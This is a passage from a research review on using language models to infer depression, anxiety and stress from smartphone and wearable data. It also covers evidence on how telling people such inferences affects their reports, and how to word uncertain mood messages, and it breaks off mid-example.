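Reviewers have often overlooked calibration too. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* lists eight earlier reviews that covered only classification and discrimination. *Risk prediction models for depression in cancer survivors* did check for calibration, and rated every study it included at high risk of bias, partly because of missing calibration tests.

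## Language models that read sensor data

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers now give such models phone and watch data and ask them to infer someone's mental health. They hope that a model trained on much of what people have written about sleep, movement and depression will need few or no labelled examples. A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary sentences, so the same software could make the inference and write the message the user sees.

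### How the data reach the model

The simplest way to give a language model sensor data is to write the numbers out as text. In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned each student's phone record into a table with a row for each day or week and a column for each feature. They renamed the features to show what each one measured and its unit. The model receives this table in its prompt, so the only sensor data it gets is what the developer chose to include.

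Developers can also let the model query the sensor data. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model eight tools, which are small programs it can call. One summarizes the day, another reports screen use over chosen hours, and another compares the data with the person's own average at that time of day. The model usually makes 6 to 12 calls before it answers. Ordinary code does the counting and averaging, because language models can be unreliable at arithmetic on tables of numbers.

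The third method is further training. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, took a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and trained it to predict anxiety or depression scores from 0 to 6. The model first writes a summary of 14 days of data, then predicts the score from that summary alone. During training it makes eight attempts at each example, and each attempt earns a reward of

exp(−(p − y)² / 2.88)

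where p is the predicted score and y the true one. An exact prediction earns 1, while being off by one point earns 0.71, by two points 0.25 and by three points 0.04. The training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Nobody has to write ideal summaries for the model to copy, because it learns what to put in a summary from how well the predictions turn out.

### From one student's data to a sentence

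*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that needs no further training. The system infers whether a person's symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened since an earlier questionnaire. It uses the person's answers to that questionnaire, sensor data from the two weeks before it, and sensor data from the two weeks before a later date, at least 50 days after the questionnaire. The paper includes the system's full output for one student in GLOBEM, the four-year university dataset described earlier.

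The software first writes each feature as a list of daily values under a readable name, such as "Time After Wake Up (min)". The language model then answers four prompts, on sleep, activity, location and phone use. Each prompt contains a sentence or two of background from published research and an instruction to compare the two periods. For this student, the text on sleep described fewer nights with very little sleep and more regular wake times, although sleep was still often short. The other texts described steadier movement from day to day and more phone unlocks and calls.

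A fifth prompt combined the four texts with the student's first depression score, and the model's response was that the student had "likely improved". The last prompt contained the two PHQ-2 questions, on low mood and loss of interest, with an instruction to relate the changes to each. The final output was the label "improved", with an explanation that more regular sleep, steadier movement and more phone use suggested less withdrawal and somewhat more interest in things.

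Parts of the model's reasoning are doubtful, even though the response reads like a careful clinical note. The first period had many gaps in the data, and the model counted "less data loss" as a sign of recovery, but a changed phone setting could have had the same effect. The model also treated an earlier first unlock after midnight as a sign that the student was engaging with the phone sooner. The student may only have still been awake, and in GLOBEM, students with more depression unlocked their phones more at night.

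The prompts are also biased towards finding improvement. They include an instruction to treat partial easing as meaningful improvement, but no matching instruction for a slight worsening.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

The table shows the main results. For Wang and colleagues, these come from the version of PULSE that had no access to the person's current diary entry.

| Study | Test data | Were the test people new? | Self-reports among the inputs? | Result | Simple baseline |
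|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, best language models | 215 students, four levels of severity | No | Yes, earlier labelled records | 60% correct | 55%, by always answering "normal" |
| Fan and colleagues, TimeSRL | GLOBEM students, scores from 0 to 6 | Yes, with a possible exception for returning students | No | Average error of 1.24 points for anxiety and 1.22 for depression | None in the results tables |
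| Wang and colleagues, PULSE | 50 cancer survivors, 4,112 surveys | Yes | Yes, past answers | Balanced accuracy of 0.64 | 0.50, by guessing |
| Ji and colleagues, OAK-Mind, change in depression | 124 GLOBEM students and 40 from a second dataset | Yes | Yes, the first questionnaire | 56% and 52% correct | 45% and 40%, by always answering "no change" |

The comparison by Feng and colleagues is the least favourable to language models. It used 24,778 records from the five-year College Experience dataset of Dartmouth students. The models used one week of phone data to predict how severe a student's symptoms would be a week later, as measured by the PHQ-4, a four-item questionnaire on depression and anxiety. Their scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels of severity. A Transformer, a type of neural network, scored 0.58 after training on the students' data, while logistic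 regression scored 0.50 and the best language models 0.44.

The Transformer's result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new users, because every test student also had earlier records in the training data. Adding student identity as an input raised the deep-learning models' macro-F1 by more than 0.3, so much of their success relied on each student's usual symptom level. Two quite different networks also had identical results for severe cases. Both detected 49% of these cases, and 92% of the cases they flagged were severe. That could be a copying error in the paper, or both networks may have learned which students usually had severe symptoms.

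Without labelled examples, two of the three Qwen models labelled every record "normal", which was right 55% of the time, and GPT-4.1 labelled nearly every record "mild". The models did best when the prompt included an earlier record with its correct label, either the most recent or the most similar one. All four then scored about 0.44, although they ranged from a small open model to GPT-4.1. One likely reason is that they mostly repeated the label in the example. A baseline that carried forward the student's last known level would test this, but the main comparison does not include one.

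TimeSRL's task was harder because it made predictions without self-reports and Fan and colleagues tested it on a year of GLOBEM data not used in training. They describe the years as having no students in common. But some GLOBEM students took part in more than one year, so this is true only if the researchers removed the repeat participants.

TimeSRL's average error was 0.04 points lower than the best conventional model's for both anxiety and depression. The differences were statistically significant but far too small to change what an app should tell anyone. The paper also reports a 57.6% improvement for depression, but that is relative to the same small model before training, which had an average error of 2.88 points on a 0-to-6 scale.

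An average error of 1.2 points is hard to judge without knowing the error from guessing the same score for everyone. Suppose that of 100 students, 30 score 0, 30 score 1, 20 score 2, 10 score 3, 5 score 4 and 5 score 5. Guessing 1 for everyone would give an average error of 1.05 points without any phone data. Such a guess may do worse on the real distribution, but the results tables do not show what its error would be.

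TimeSRL's more impressive result is its transfer between datasets. After training on the College Experience data, it had an average error on GLOBEM of 1.29 points for anxiety and 1.43 for depression, compared with 1.54 and 3.19 for Reorder, the method that did best across years in the original GLOBEM tests. Reorder's depression error is a very weak baseline, because guessing 3 for everyone could never be wrong by more than 3 points. Still, a language model can read whatever features a dataset has, while Reorder could use only those the two datasets share. This is an advantage because studies in this field define their features so differently.

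PULSE predicted momentary states rather than depression. The cancer survivors answered three surveys a day for five weeks. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted whether their positive feelings and their negative feelings were each stronger than usual for them, whether they wanted to change how they felt, and whether they were available for support. Without the current diary entry, its balanced accuracy across these four outcomes averaged 0.637 with tools and 0.515, close to guessing, with a fixed summary. Adding the diary entry raised these averages to 0.725 with tools and 0.601 with the summary.

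Besides sensor data, the model that scored 0.637 could still look up the person's answers from the previous two weeks and read pieces of old diary entries. After each survey, it also received feedback on whether the person had both wanted to change their feelings and been available. Conventional models that used only sensor data scored about 0.51. The reported baselines do not include one that repeats the person's last answer, which would have shown how much the sensors added.

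The results for availability suggest that the predictions relied heavily on past answers. With the diary included, balanced accuracy was 0.722 when Wang and colleagues pooled all the surveys, but averaged 0.603 when they calculated it for each person separately. A model can raise the pooled figure, but not the per-person one, just by learning who usually says yes.

OAK-Mind has the most informative baseline of the four, because always answering "no change" means carrying forward the person's last score. For depression, the system was right for about 69 of the 124 GLOBEM students, compared with 56 for the baseline, and for about 21 of the 40 people in the College Experience sample, compared with 16. For anxiety, its accuracy was 45% in GLOBEM and 48% in College Experience, compared with 42% and 35% for the baseline. Accuracy measured on 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage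 points, and the GLOBEM gain for anxiety is only 3 points, so only the GLOBEM result for depression offers much evidence that the system beats the baseline.

Even that gain may come partly from the first questionnaire score. People with unusually high scores tend to score lower next time, and people who score 0 can only stay the same or get worse. A rule based on the first score alone might therefore beat a prediction of "no change" without any phone data, and Ji and colleagues do not report testing one. But the conventional models were also given the first score and reached at most 47% for depression in GLOBEM, so the first score may not explain the whole gain.

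Breaking the task into steps helped. When GPT-5.4, the model behind OAK-Mind in this test, received the same data in a single prompt, its results matched the "no change" baseline on every measure in three of the four tests. Answering "no change" for everyone would also produce those results.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) describes a study in which language models analysed teenagers' smartphone data and predicted depressed moods within days. The team is now developing an app to respond to such predictions. The study's leader, Isaac Treves, refers to analysing "smartphone text entries", which may reveal mood much more directly than steps or sleep. Success with text would not show that a language model can infer depression from passive sensing. As with PULSE, a fair test would compare the predictions with the teenager's last reported mood.

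### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

A label such as "improved" does not include the probability that it is right. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may be poorly calibrated.

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "worsened" 60%, "stable" 30% and "improved" 10%, a developer can use 60% as the confidence in "worsened". This works poorly when the model has already written out its reasoning. After a paragraph that ends in "likely improved", the model will probably give the label "improved" a probability close to 100%. That probability reflects how well the label matches the explanation, and is a poor measure of how strong the sensor evidence is.

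A developer can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times. The software normally picks each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. If seven out of ten answers are "worsened", the confidence is 70%. This is slow and expensive for a system like PULSE, where one prediction takes 30 to 90 seconds and about 88,000 input tokens.

A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Wang and colleagues ran the version with a fixed summary up to seven times for each survey and took the majority answer. This narrowed its gap with the version that had tools only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.126. If the errors had been random, voting should have cancelled many of them, so the model was probably making the same mistakes each time. Seven matching answers would then look nearly certain even when they were wrong.

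PULSE also provides some evidence that a model's stated confidence in its judgements about mood tracks their accuracy. The model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each set of predictions. Accuracy averaged 66.9% when the confidence was below 0.65, 74.1% when it was between 0.65 and 0.80, and 82.5% when it was above 0.80. For predictions of whether people wanted to change their feelings, balanced accuracy rose from 65.5% at a confidence of about 0.40 to 92.2% at 0.85 or more. Of these 4,112 predictions, only 55 were in the lowest confidence group and 348 in the highest. An app could use stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer.

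But it could not show users the number as a probability. Wang and colleagues state that they did not test calibration. Their prompt defined only the two ends of the scale, "not at all" and "entirely" confident, and the model gave one figure for a whole set of predictions, including physical pain, mood and availability. A confidence of 0.8 was therefore not the probability of any particular event.

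The calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 mentioned earlier, for confidence that language models state in words, come from general question-answering and may not carry over to judgements about mood. A model could usually have learned the answer to a factual question from text, but two weeks of step counts may not contain enough information to determine how someone feels. In that case, a well-calibrated model's estimates would have to stay close to the base rate, even if the model could write at length about the data.

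The type of output also matters. When PULSE gave yes-or-no answers, it predicted stronger negative feelings than usual in 30% of surveys, close to the true rate of about 32%. But when the same model scored negative feelings, its average score was about 6.2, while the true average was about 3.2. Its average error was 4.21 points, so answering zero every time would have been more accurate, with an average error of about 3.2. A message based on the model's scores would have greatly exaggerated how bad these people felt.

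### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

Most changes in sleep or movement have more than one plausible explanation, but a user who reads a detailed one may assume that the inference behind it is sound.

| Change in the data | Story in which the person is getting worse | Story in which the person is well or getting better |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping longer | Oversleeping, a symptom of depression | Catching up after short nights |
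| Spending more time at home | Withdrawing from other people | Revising for an exam |
| Travelling more | Dealing with stressful errands | Enjoying going out again |
| Unlocking the phone more | Checking it anxiously | Getting back in touch with friends |

The background knowledge in OAK-Mind's prompts describes a modest increase in phone use as a possible sign of recovery from depression, but links more screen time and more frequent unlocking with worse anxiety symptoms. A student who unlocked her phone more often could therefore get one message that her depression was easing and another that her anxiety was rising, each with a sensible explanation based on the same unlocks.

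Fan and colleagues give a similar example of two students who move around less, use their phones late at night and sleep in fragments. One is becoming depressed, and the other has exams that week. The researchers argue that a language model can tell the two apart by the order and duration of the changes. That may be possible with a long enough record, but they use this claim to justify their design and do not test it on such a pair.

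The TimeSRL case study shows how much explanations of the same data can differ. GPT-5.0, Qwen3-4B and the trained TimeSRL model each summarised the same 14 days of data from one student, including a night of 2.3 hours' sleep. GPT-5.0's summary described avoidance and social withdrawal, and the model predicted an anxiety score of 4. Qwen3-4B's described isolation and disrupted sleep, and it predicted 6, the maximum. TimeSRL's described a bad night among fairly stable days, and it predicted 1, which was correct. The researchers chose this example to illustrate TimeSRL's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often the model is right. But someone who saw only GPT-5.0's explanation would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

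Ji and colleagues describe another student, whose depression score was 0 both times. They compared OAK-Mind with a version that analysed all the data in one prompt. Both found that the student's sleep had worsened but that activity and movement had increased somewhat. OAK-Mind correctly predicted no change, while the other version gave more weight to sleep and wrongly predicted that the student had got worse. The two explanations included most of the same facts but weighted them differently, and the sensor data cannot show which weighting is right.

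Writing an explanation first can reduce accuracy. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-5.0 and the untrained Qwen3-4B to summarise the data before predicting a score, the average error rose in all eight comparisons. For depression in the College Experience data, GPT-5.0's error rose from 1.70 to 2.22 points. In the case study, the summaries emphasised the most alarming days, and the predictions matched the summaries. Summarising first helped only after the researchers trained the model on real scores.

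The scientific background in OAK-Mind's prompts also made little difference to how well it predicted depression in GLOBEM. Ji and colleagues drew this background from a database built from more than 48,000 items of research literature. Without this background, accuracy fell from 56% to 53%, a difference of about four of the 124 students, and macro-F1 rose slightly. The full system gave about 55 students a wrong label, each with an explanation.

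TimeSRL's prediction depends only on the written summary, so a clinician can read exactly what the prediction relied on. But the summary may omit something important or misdescribe the data, and Fan and colleagues warn that a readable summary is not necessarily a faithful one. Ji and colleagues did not check whether OAK-Mind's texts describe the sensor data accurately.

Developers could test a system's explanations by comparing each statement about the data with the record, for example by counting the nights of short sleep. If the system compares two periods, they could also swap the earlier and later sensor data while leaving the first questionnaire score unchanged. If the system finds signs of recovery in both orders, its explanation does not depend on how the sensor data changed.

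## Experiments on telling people what a system infers about them

An app that tells users "you slept badly" or "you seem stressed" may change how they feel, or at least what they report on their next questionnaire. Researchers can measure this effect by giving people false messages. If they assign the messages at random, the messages are unrelated to people's real states, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the messages or chance.

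### False sleep scores

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) is the experiment that most resembles using an ordinary wearable. Sixty-three people with insomnia received a watch that supposedly measured their sleep. At each person's usual time of getting up, the watch showed a made-up result for sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. A randomly chosen 32 people saw a bad result, and the other 31 saw a good one. Participants rated their symptoms just before seeing the result, then at noon, at 3 p.m. and in the evening.

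By evening, people who had seen the bad result rated themselves 0.79 standard deviations lower on alert thinking and 0.55 higher on sleepiness and fatigue than people who had seen the good result. With a difference of 0.79, a randomly chosen person from the bad-result group would report being less alert than a randomly chosen person from the good-result group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Positive mood also rose more between getting up and noon in people who had seen the good result.

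The two groups scored almost the same on a computer test of sustained attention (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations), so the message may have changed how people judged their day more than how well they functioned. But with 63 people, the confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone saw either a good or a bad result, so the comparison also can't show whether the bad result did harm or the good one helped.

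An earlier experiment, *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (Draganich and Erdal, 2014), found an effect on performance itself. The researchers attached 50 students to a machine that recorded their brain waves and said the machine could work out how much REM sleep they had had the night before. Half were told that they had spent 28.7% of the night in REM sleep, which the researchers described as above average, and half were told 16.2%, described as below average. The students then heard a number every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the number before it. The "above average" group scored 34.8 out of 50 and the "below average" group 22.1. How well the students thought they had slept made no difference to their scores.

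That gap is about two standard deviations, a very large effect for one sentence about sleep. The experimenter knew which result each student had received and could have influenced them unintentionally. When Draganich and Erdal repeated the experiment with 114 students, 56 of whom received a false result, a second experimenter gave the tests without knowing which result each student had received. The gap shrank to about 0.8 standard deviations (32.2 against 26.2). Students with the better result also produced more words in a test of verbal fluency (51.0 against 43.9), but two other tests showed no significant difference.

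No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. The closest study is *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance*, which used a clock that ran fast or slow to mislead 16 people about how long they had slept. After five hours in bed, brain activity typical of sleepiness rose less in people who believed they had slept for eight. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers call for a study with outcomes fixed in advance.

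The shrinking effect and the lack of an independent replication are better reasons to doubt the placebo-sleep study than the objection published in The Conversation, that nobody recorded how much the students had really slept. That omission matters less because random assignment should spread good and bad sleepers evenly between the groups, and the students' own sleep ratings were nearly unrelated to the result they received.

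Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, asked people without known sleep problems to keep a sleep diary for a week, then emailed them a false sleep score. Some received "Congratulations!" and a score of 92 out of 100 in green, while others received "Sorry!" and a score of 22 in red, with an unhappy face. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score made no significant difference to racing thoughts at bedtime, anxiety or the sleep they recorded in their diaries the following week.

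This does not contradict the insomnia experiment, because Robson and colleagues measured how people slept, whereas Gavriloff and colleagues measured how people fared the day after the message. Robson's participants may also have trusted a score based on their own diary less than they would have trusted one from a device. Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may be unaffected by a single bad score, but that daily scores could still have an effect. However, their participants averaged 9.3 on a sleep questionnaire on which a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep.

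Few wearable users think the devices harm their sleep or worsen their stress. In *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a Canadian survey, 44% of users said their wearable improved their sleep, 48% said it had no effect and 4.5% said it made their sleep worse. The answers about stress were almost the same. But users can hardly know how they would have slept without the device, and people who found it upsetting may have stopped wearing it.

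### Heart rate and the word "stressed"

People can't observe their own sleep, so it makes sense for them to believe a device about it, but they might be expected to trust themselves more about their current feelings. Hollis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On Being Told How We Feel* with 64 people and a sensor that measures skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The system told some participants that the readings showed how "stressed" they were, told others that the readings showed how "alert and engaged" they were, and gave the rest no interpretation.

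The wording significantly changed the emotions people reported. Participants described how they had checked the system's output, yet they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had access to something about their emotions that they did not. In a separate survey of 188 people by the same team, many expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively.

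True readings can also change what people report. Van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues (2015), in *In Sync*, had people do 20 one-minute tasks, such as mental arithmetic or watching a video of a quiet beach, and rate their stress after each. One group saw their own heart rate on the screen throughout. Another saw the same display but believed it showed their stress level. A third wore the electrodes but saw no display. The analysis covered 66 people.

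Feedback made people's stress ratings follow their heart rate more closely, so they reported more stress on the tasks where their heart beat faster. It didn't make them more or less stressed on average. The type of feedback explained about 28% of the variation between people in how closely their ratings matched their heart rate. The match may also have been closer when people believed that the display showed stress (p = 0.057).

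van Dijk and colleagues offer two explanations. The display may have helped people notice what was happening in their bodies, or people may simply have read their answer off the screen. They point out that their experiment cannot separate these, and that false heart-rate readings could.

Experiments with false heartbeats suggest that people use the signal even when it is wrong. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, covers 22 studies of heartbeat feedback. In the earliest, by Valins, men looked at pictures of semi-nude women while listening to a recording they believed was their own heartbeat. They reported the most desire when the heartbeat sped up. Two replications also found this, but results for a slowing heartbeat were mixed. It led to higher ratings than a steady heartbeat in the original study and one replication, but to the lowest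 ratings in the other.

*Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* (Parrotta, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of false feedback on pain instead of desire. Before each electric shock, 34 people listened to a heartbeat for a minute. When the heartbeat was faster than their own, they rated the same shock as more intense than when it was slower (0.57 standard deviations). Their real heart rate also fell slightly, as it tends to do when people expect something painful. The effects were much weaker in 29 other people who heard a tone that did not sound like a heart. The experiment measured pain, not mood, but it suggests that false feedback about the body can change both what a person reports and what a sensor records.

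*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, found that people who were certain about their feelings trusted themselves over the watch. Data suggesting they were worse than they felt still worried some of them. Some felt better after seeing good data, but a few who felt bad were annoyed or hurt when the data seemed to contradict how they felt.

The label may most harm people who are already anxious. Some people find a pounding heart frightening in itself, a trait that researchers call anxiety sensitivity. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiment, people with more of this trait reported more stress when the display was labelled as stress, but not when the same display was labelled as heart rate. An app that looks for anxiety would send the word "stressed" to these same people.

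### Telling people that they may be depressed

The experiments so far deal with tiredness, stress and pain over minutes or hours. For depression, the largest source of evidence is DISCOVER, a German trial of online screening. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 948 people who had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and had no recent diagnosis or treatment. The trial randomly assigned them to three groups. One received no result. Another was told that they had significant depressive symptoms and should see a health professional. The third received the same information tailored to them, including a list of the symptoms they had just reported.

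Most of the feared harms did not appear. People who received a result were no more likely than the others to end up with a wrong diagnosis or unnecessary treatment, and their depression was no more likely to get clearly worse. The worrying exception was that, after a month, thoughts of death or self-harm had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who received the standard message, compared with 6.4% of people who received no message. The figure for the tailored message was 8.1%, which did not differ significantly from no message.

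This may be a chance finding. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, so about one could reach significance by luck, and the difference was no longer significant after six months. However, they conclude that they cannot rule out a real effect. *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that feedback neither reduced depression nor led to sufficient care.

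People in DISCOVER had just answered nine questions about their symptoms, so the result can't have been a complete surprise. An inference from phone data may come without warning and is much more likely to be wrong.

A sham genetic test comes closer to that situation. In *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) randomly told people that they did or did not carry a genetic risk for depression. Everyone then filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, which asks about the past two weeks. The review *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025) gives the average scores as 13.9 for people told they had the risk and 11.1 for people told they did not.

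The test result could not have changed the two weeks before it, so it must have changed how people remembered or described those weeks. People told that they had a genetic risk of high blood pressure scored lower than those told that they had a genetic risk of depression, so bad news in general doesn't explain the difference. A video explaining that genes do not determine a person's fate did not remove the difference, although in a related experiment such a video made people less pessimistic about their future.

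### When the message changes the answer

Researchers use the Beck inventory and the PHQ-9 as reference standards for evaluating depression models. If a message can raise a user's score on these questionnaires, the user's answers after receiving it are poor evidence that the message was right.

Suppose an app flags 200 of 1,000 users at random and tells them "You seem stressed". Without the message, 30% of users would say they feel stressed. Suppose also that the message persuades a quarter of the flagged users who would otherwise have said no.

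| Group | People | Would report stress without a message | Report stress after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at random | 200 | 60 (30%) | 95 (47.5%) |
| Not flagged | 800 | 240 (30%) | 240 (30%) |

The flags contain no information, yet flagged users now report stress much more often than other users. When scored against these reports, the random flags have an AUC of about 0.56, nearly the 0.57 that Müller and colleagues found for real GPS data in their national sample. If the app had given everyone it flagged a 48% chance of stress, a reliability diagram would show almost no error for that group, although their true chance before the message was 30%.

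Reassuring messages cause the opposite problem. If an app tells people they seem fine and some of them then play down their symptoms, some of the cases it missed will go unrecorded.

The damage grows when the developer uses the answers to retrain or recalibrate the model. The new version produces the higher figure, and users who defer to it give answers that confirm it again. Methods that continually update on new outcomes are especially vulnerable, because most of those outcomes come from people who have already seen a message.

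The simplest protection is for the app to collect and store the user's answer before showing the inference. This keeps that day's message from affecting the answer, though the previous day's message may still affect it. A stronger method is to withhold messages from a random share of users and test calibration only on them. In the invented example, this group would report stress 30% of the time whether flagged or not, so the developer would see that the flags were worthless. Comparing this group with users who received messages would also show how much the messages change answers.

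An outside interviewer who doesn't know what the app inferred is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the interviewer still relies on the person's memory, and the sham genetic test changed what people remembered.

The problem is harder when a message changes how people feel, not just what they report. The people with insomnia who read that they had slept badly may have felt more tired by evening. If so, an app that told them "you will feel tired today" would have been correct only because its message caused the tiredness. The developer would see an accurate prediction even though the message had harmed the user.

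### How readers understand uncertainty

Careful wording might reduce these effects, but readers do not always understand a sentence as its writer intended. The best-studied example is the wording used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries read such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the number beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

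For a depression app, the second error is more serious. Most of the app's probabilities will be low, so a reader who pulls them towards 50% will overestimate her risk. "You may be depressed" is even worse, because "may" could mean any probability from 1% to 99%.

Percentages can also mislead people who aren't told what they are percentages of. *Reckoning with Risk* (2002), by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, describes a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant carried a 30 to 50% chance of sexual problems. Some thought this meant problems in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. They became less anxious about the drug once he said that three to five out of every ten patients had a problem. A calibrated model that reports "a 17% chance of depression" estimates that 17 of every 100 people with the user's result are depressed. The user could make a similar mistake and think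 that she is slightly depressed, or that she is depressed about one day in six.

Counts of people, which researchers call natural frequencies, also make it easier to see what a flag means. Here is one model described in two ways:

- In percentages, 10% of users have symptoms. The model flags 65% of users with symptoms and 35% of users without.
- In natural frequencies, 100 of 1,000 users have symptoms, and the model flags 65 of them. It also flags 315 of the other 900. So 65 of the 380 flagged users have symptoms.

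Many readers of the percentages guess that a flagged person has a 65% chance of having symptoms. The correct answer is 17%, which the second description nearly states. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, found that about 4% of people solved such problems when they saw percentages and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. Because three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies, an app should calculate the answer and state it.

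A language model's answers can also express uncertainty in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

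People tend to trust language models too much when the wording of an answer doesn't show how uncertain the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers after seeing the models' explanations. Readers overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and the readers'.

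A system such as OAK-Mind can write a detailed explanation for a wrong mood label, and a reader would probably find the label more convincing with the explanation than without it. This is a reason to keep messages about inferred mood short.

In the experiments with language models, the questions had correct answers and readers had no private knowledge of them. But someone who reads a message about her own mood can compare it with how she feels. The people in Hollis and colleagues' experiment deferred to the system even though they could make this comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether "I'm not sure, but you seem low" leads to less deference than "you seem low".

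### Stay silent, describe, ask, estimate or name

An AI system that infers a user's mood can do one of five things with the inference, and there is a serious argument for each.

Trial evidence supports staying silent about what the system infers. In DISCOVER, telling people about a positive result on a good questionnaire produced no measurable benefit, and Sikorski and colleagues cite another randomised trial that found none. A phone model is much less accurate than a questionnaire, so its messages should do even less good. The drawback of silence is that it leaves some people's distress unnoticed. In the example of 1,000 users, 100 have symptoms, and a model that flags people would alert 65 of them, while a silent app would alert none. Some of those 65 may have nobody else who would notice. Silence is also hard to defend if the app keeps the inference and uses it, since users can't correct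 something they have never seen.

Describing the behaviour avoids any claim about mood. The user can check a statement such as "You slept about five hours on four nights this week, and your average is seven", and she knows whether a new baby or a deadline explains it. But a description can still affect her. In the insomnia and placebo-sleep experiments, false messages about sleep alone changed how people felt or performed. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables* reports that between 9% and 50% of people with insomnia have a marked mismatch between their own estimate of their sleep and a sensor's, usually because their own is lower. Such a person may hear "you slept seven hours" as a claim that nothing is wrong.

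Behaviour records also contain mistakes. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress chatbot that used data from a wearable ring, one participant's runs appeared as swimming. A good description would therefore leave out verdicts such as "poor" or a score of 22 out of 100 shown in red, and let the user change the record.

**Asking** has the strongest support from the prediction studies, where a few daily questions usually improved estimates more than any sensor did. People may also prefer it. A participant in *MEM-STRESS* whose chatbot had no sensor data suggested adding a wearable that "asks about what happened at that point of day".

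An app that asks "You seem down. Is everything all right?" reveals its inference and may prompt the answer it suggests. A neutral question such as "How have you been feeling this week?" avoids this, at least if the app also asks it at random times, so that users can't infer from being asked that something looked wrong. Asking at random times also provides answers from people the model did not flag, which are needed to check its calibration.

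Even a neutral question is not entirely harmless. Kassam and Mendes, in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult arithmetic task designed to make them angry or ashamed, and found that their bodies reacted differently depending on whether they were asked about their emotions. People also tire of questions, and some will say "fine" when they are not. An app that asks must have a response ready for anyone who reports thinking about suicide.

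Stating a probability gives the user the most information. A man who has had three episodes of depression might call his doctor at 17%, while someone with no history might reasonably wait. Neither could make that decision from a bare question or a description of their sleep. But the probability has to be right, and hardly any passive-sensing model has been shown to be calibrated in the people who use it.

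A probability can also falsely reassure people. In the example, 35 of the 620 users the model does not flag have symptoms. If the app told all 620 that their risk was only 6%, some of those 35 might dismiss their low mood.

**Naming the state**, as in "you are depressed", is the easiest message to understand and the hardest to ignore. Kaya and colleagues describe some patients who welcomed the label, feeling relief and less shame once they saw their depression as an illness. They also describe a survey in which 86% of people said that a high-risk genetic result would motivate them to get psychological help. The survey respondents were imagining a result, though, and the DISCOVER participants, who received a real one, did not get noticeably more care. A label is easiest to justify when the user supplies it. If she has told an AI system that she has felt hopeless since Monday, it can repeat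 that without inferring anything.

A message sent to people with a 17% chance of having symptoms reaches about five people without them for every one with them, so it is worth sending only if the benefit to that one person is more than about five times the harm to each of the others. A short question easily meets that condition because it does so little harm. "You are depressed" probably doesn't, given how false messages affected people's memories and energy. A stated probability falls somewhere in between, and whether it meets the condition depends heavily on the wording.

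A caveat is useful only if it is stronger where the evidence is weaker. If an app shows "this may not be accurate" under a step count, a sleep total and a depression estimate alike, the user can't tell which of the three to doubt, and she will probably stop reading the warning.

### One estimate in three versions

Take the 17% from the earlier calculation for Kintsugi's open voice model, which assumed that 10% of users score 10 or more on the depression questionnaire. An app has analysed a user's morning recording and flagged it. It could send this:

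> Your voice shows signs of depression. We recommend that you seek help.

About 83 of every 100 people who received this message would score below the cut-off. The message also presents a questionnaire score as an illness and does not indicate that the software could be wrong. "Shows signs" suggests that the software found something a doctor would recognise, but it only produced a score.

A cautious company might send this instead:

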